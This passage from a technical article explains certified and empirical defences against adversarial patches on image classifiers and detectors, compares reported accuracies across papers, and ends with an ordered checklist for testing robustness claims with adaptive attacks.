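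Their attack with plain coloured rectangles suggests that the kind of perturbation mattered a lot. It reduced the denoising network's accuracy to 0% while covering an average of 0.48% of the image, or about 240 pixels at 224×224. The same attack had covered 5.41% on an ordinary ResNet-50. The rectangles contain no optimised texture, so the denoising network seems to have been unusually sensitive to large local changes.

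The defence made targeted attacks slightly harder. With 4% textured patches, TPA produced the chosen class on 94.6% of images and covered 13.4% of the picture on average, compared with 99.7% and 10.0% on the ordinary ResNet-50.

### What a certificate adds

A certified defence provides a lower limit on accuracy. For each certified image, a proof guarantees that no patch up to a stated size can change the correct answer, whichever optimiser the attacker uses. PatchGuard, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, works as follows:

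1. Use a network in which each feature depends on only a small square of the image, such as 17×17 pixels. A patch can then affect only the features in a small window.
2. For each class, set negative evidence to 0 and find the window with the most evidence for that class.
3. Remove that window's evidence and add up the rest.
4. Return the class with the highest remaining total.

If the patch is p pixels wide, each feature depends on r×r pixels and neighbouring features are s pixels apart, the window must be

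w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features wide. For p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, this gives a window of 6×6 features.

Suppose the evidence for a wrong class totals 50 outside the window that the patch affects. If the attacker adds a lot of evidence for this class inside the window, the defence removes it and 50 remains. If they add less, so that the defence removes a different window, that window must contain at least as much evidence as the patch added, and the final total still can't exceed 50.

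The attacker can also erase the correct class's evidence inside the window. Suppose this leaves 80, and the defence then removes another 15 from the strongest remaining window. The correct class still has 65, so it wins. PatchGuard certifies the image if the correct class wins this worst-case comparison against every other class for every possible patch position. It does this without running an attack, using only the clean image and its correct label.

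On ImageNet, PatchGuard classified 54.6% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 26.0% against patches covering up to 2% of the image. For the 28.6% of images that it classified correctly but that weren't certified, the proof doesn't show whether some patch would fool it. The guarantee covers only one patch per image.

PatchCleanser, a later defence, works with any classifier. It covers parts of the image with masks, arranged so that at least one of them completely hides the patch wherever it is. It certifies an image if the classifier gives the correct answer under every mask and every pair of masks. If a patch is then added to that image, the classifier still gives the correct answer under the mask that hides the patch, whatever second mask the defence adds. A wrong answer can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of those masks hides the patch and the classifier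 then gives the correct answer.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, show how far apart an attack result and a certificate can be. They used PatchCleanser on German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. A normally trained ResNet-50 had 74.6% accuracy under attack but only 4.8% certified accuracy, so its true robustness could lie anywhere between the two.

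The certificate was low partly because a single mask could hide the digits on a speed-limit sign. But the attack was also weak. It took 100 gradient steps at one random position and targeted the classifier without its defence. Even on the undefended classifier, it only reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 76.6%.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks. This raised the certified accuracy to 60.0% and the accuracy under the same kind of attack to 85.7%. The gap between the two fell from about 70 points to 26.

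Certified accuracy on ImageNet has also risen a great deal since PatchGuard. The table gives results for patches covering about 2% of the image, from tests in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | Lyu and colleagues |
| PatchCleanser, transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% | Lyu and colleagues |
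| CertMask, transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% | Lyu and colleagues |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | Zhou and colleagues |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | Zhou and colleagues |

CertMask's figure needs caution. Six of its masks hide each possible patch position. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the defence returns that class. As printed, this rule seems to let an attacker succeed with a patch that produces a wrong class under exactly six of the masks that don't hide it.

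MRCert has a lower certified accuracy than PatchCURE because it also offers a guarantee for images that may already contain a patch. The usual certificate is for a clean test image, but a camera operator doesn't know whether an incoming picture is clean. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with 16×16 patches. Of the patched images that fooled the underlying classifier, MRCert recovered and certified the correct answer for 35.1%, and PatchCURE did so for none.

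Some certificates guarantee only that the system will detect a harmful patch, not that it will recover the right answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracies of this kind of 70.1% for a transformer and 73.6% for a ResNet, again with 2% patches on ImageNet. These figures don't belong in the table above because a warning doesn't identify what the image shows.

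### Did the attack take the defence into account?

Most defences have no certificate, so their reported robustness depends entirely on the attacks their developers tried. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account while optimising the patch. A test without one shows only how the defence handles patches made for a different system.

*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that can be used without knowing the size of the patch. It uses CRAFT, a method that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns called concepts. The defence takes the two concepts that most influence the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels that activate each of them most strongly. The idea is that a patch has to influence the prediction to work, so its pixels should be among those blurred.

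Mehrotra and colleagues tested the defence with a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The defence recovered the correct answer on 94.4% to 96.0% of the patched images that had fooled the undefended network, with patches covering 1% to 3% of the picture. The paper doesn't name the attack or give its settings, and it leaves adaptive attacks to future work. It acknowledges that an attacker could manipulate the concepts, for example with a patch that spreads its influence over many of them.

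The comparison with PatchCleanser is also doubtful. Mehrotra and colleagues cut PatchCleanser's masks from six to three, and fewer masks have to be larger to cover every position. In their test, this version recovered 90.3% to 92.2% of images. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracies of 93.5% to 96.4% for PatchCleanser with a ResNet on the same dataset and patch sizes. The two papers trained their networks differently and counted different images. Even so, the three-mask version did worse against one attack than PatchCleanser normally guarantees against all attacks, which suggests that using fewer masks weakened the defence.

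Trying a different attack can change the result completely, even if the attack isn't adapted to the defence. SAC is a defence that finds and removes patches with a segmentation model. *IAP* (2025) reports that its attack, which makes patches that are hard to notice, succeeded against SAC 100% of the time, while the best of the other attacks reached 11.6%. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues tested LGS, a defence that smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ strongly, TPA's targeted success rate fell only from 99.7% to 97.5%.

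Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences. For their main comparison, they used 13 attacks to make patches on 11 undefended detectors. Average precision for detecting people was 30.7 without a defence, 76.5 with NutNet and 76.1 with PAD, the two best defences. Their worst results were 55.8 for NutNet and 41.0 for PAD, and an attacker who can choose the patch would choose the one that lowers precision most.

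Zheng and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks, which bypassed many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, and adding a smoothness term to the patch's loss helped against LGS. PAD and DIFFender were harder to bypass. The paper attributes this to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes the gradients hard to optimise, and to DIFFender's diffusion model, whose output is partly random.

Both explanations involve blocked gradients, so these two defences need further tests before anyone calls them robust. Random search doesn't need gradients, but a slow defence can still look robust partly because attacking it thoroughly takes too long. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so 10,000 queries would take about three and a half days.

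*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes a robust model from a failed attack better than most papers. It evaluates its defence mainly against the strongest adaptive attack, and separately reports results for patches optimised against the undefended detector, which are a weaker but more realistic threat.

### An order of checks

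The cheapest checks come first, because they can reveal a faulty attack before the tester spends much computation on it.

1. Run the attack on an ordinary, undefended model, and then on the tested model with a patch that covers most of the image. Both success rates should be close to 100%.
2. Compare the computed gradient with central differences for a few pixel values.
3. Run the white-box attack with both cross-entropy and the margin loss, from several starting colours and positions. Increase the number of steps tenfold until the success rate stops rising.
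4. Run a random search such as Patch-RS and a label-only attack on the same images, with the same limit on patch area. If either fools images that the white-box attack missed, look for blocked gradients or a poor choice of position.
5. If the model has a defence, repeat steps 3 and 4 through the whole defence, averaging over its random choices.
6. Count an image as withstanding the attacks only if all of them failed on it.
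7. If the defence has a certificate, report the certified accuracy beside the accuracy under attack, for the same images and patch size.
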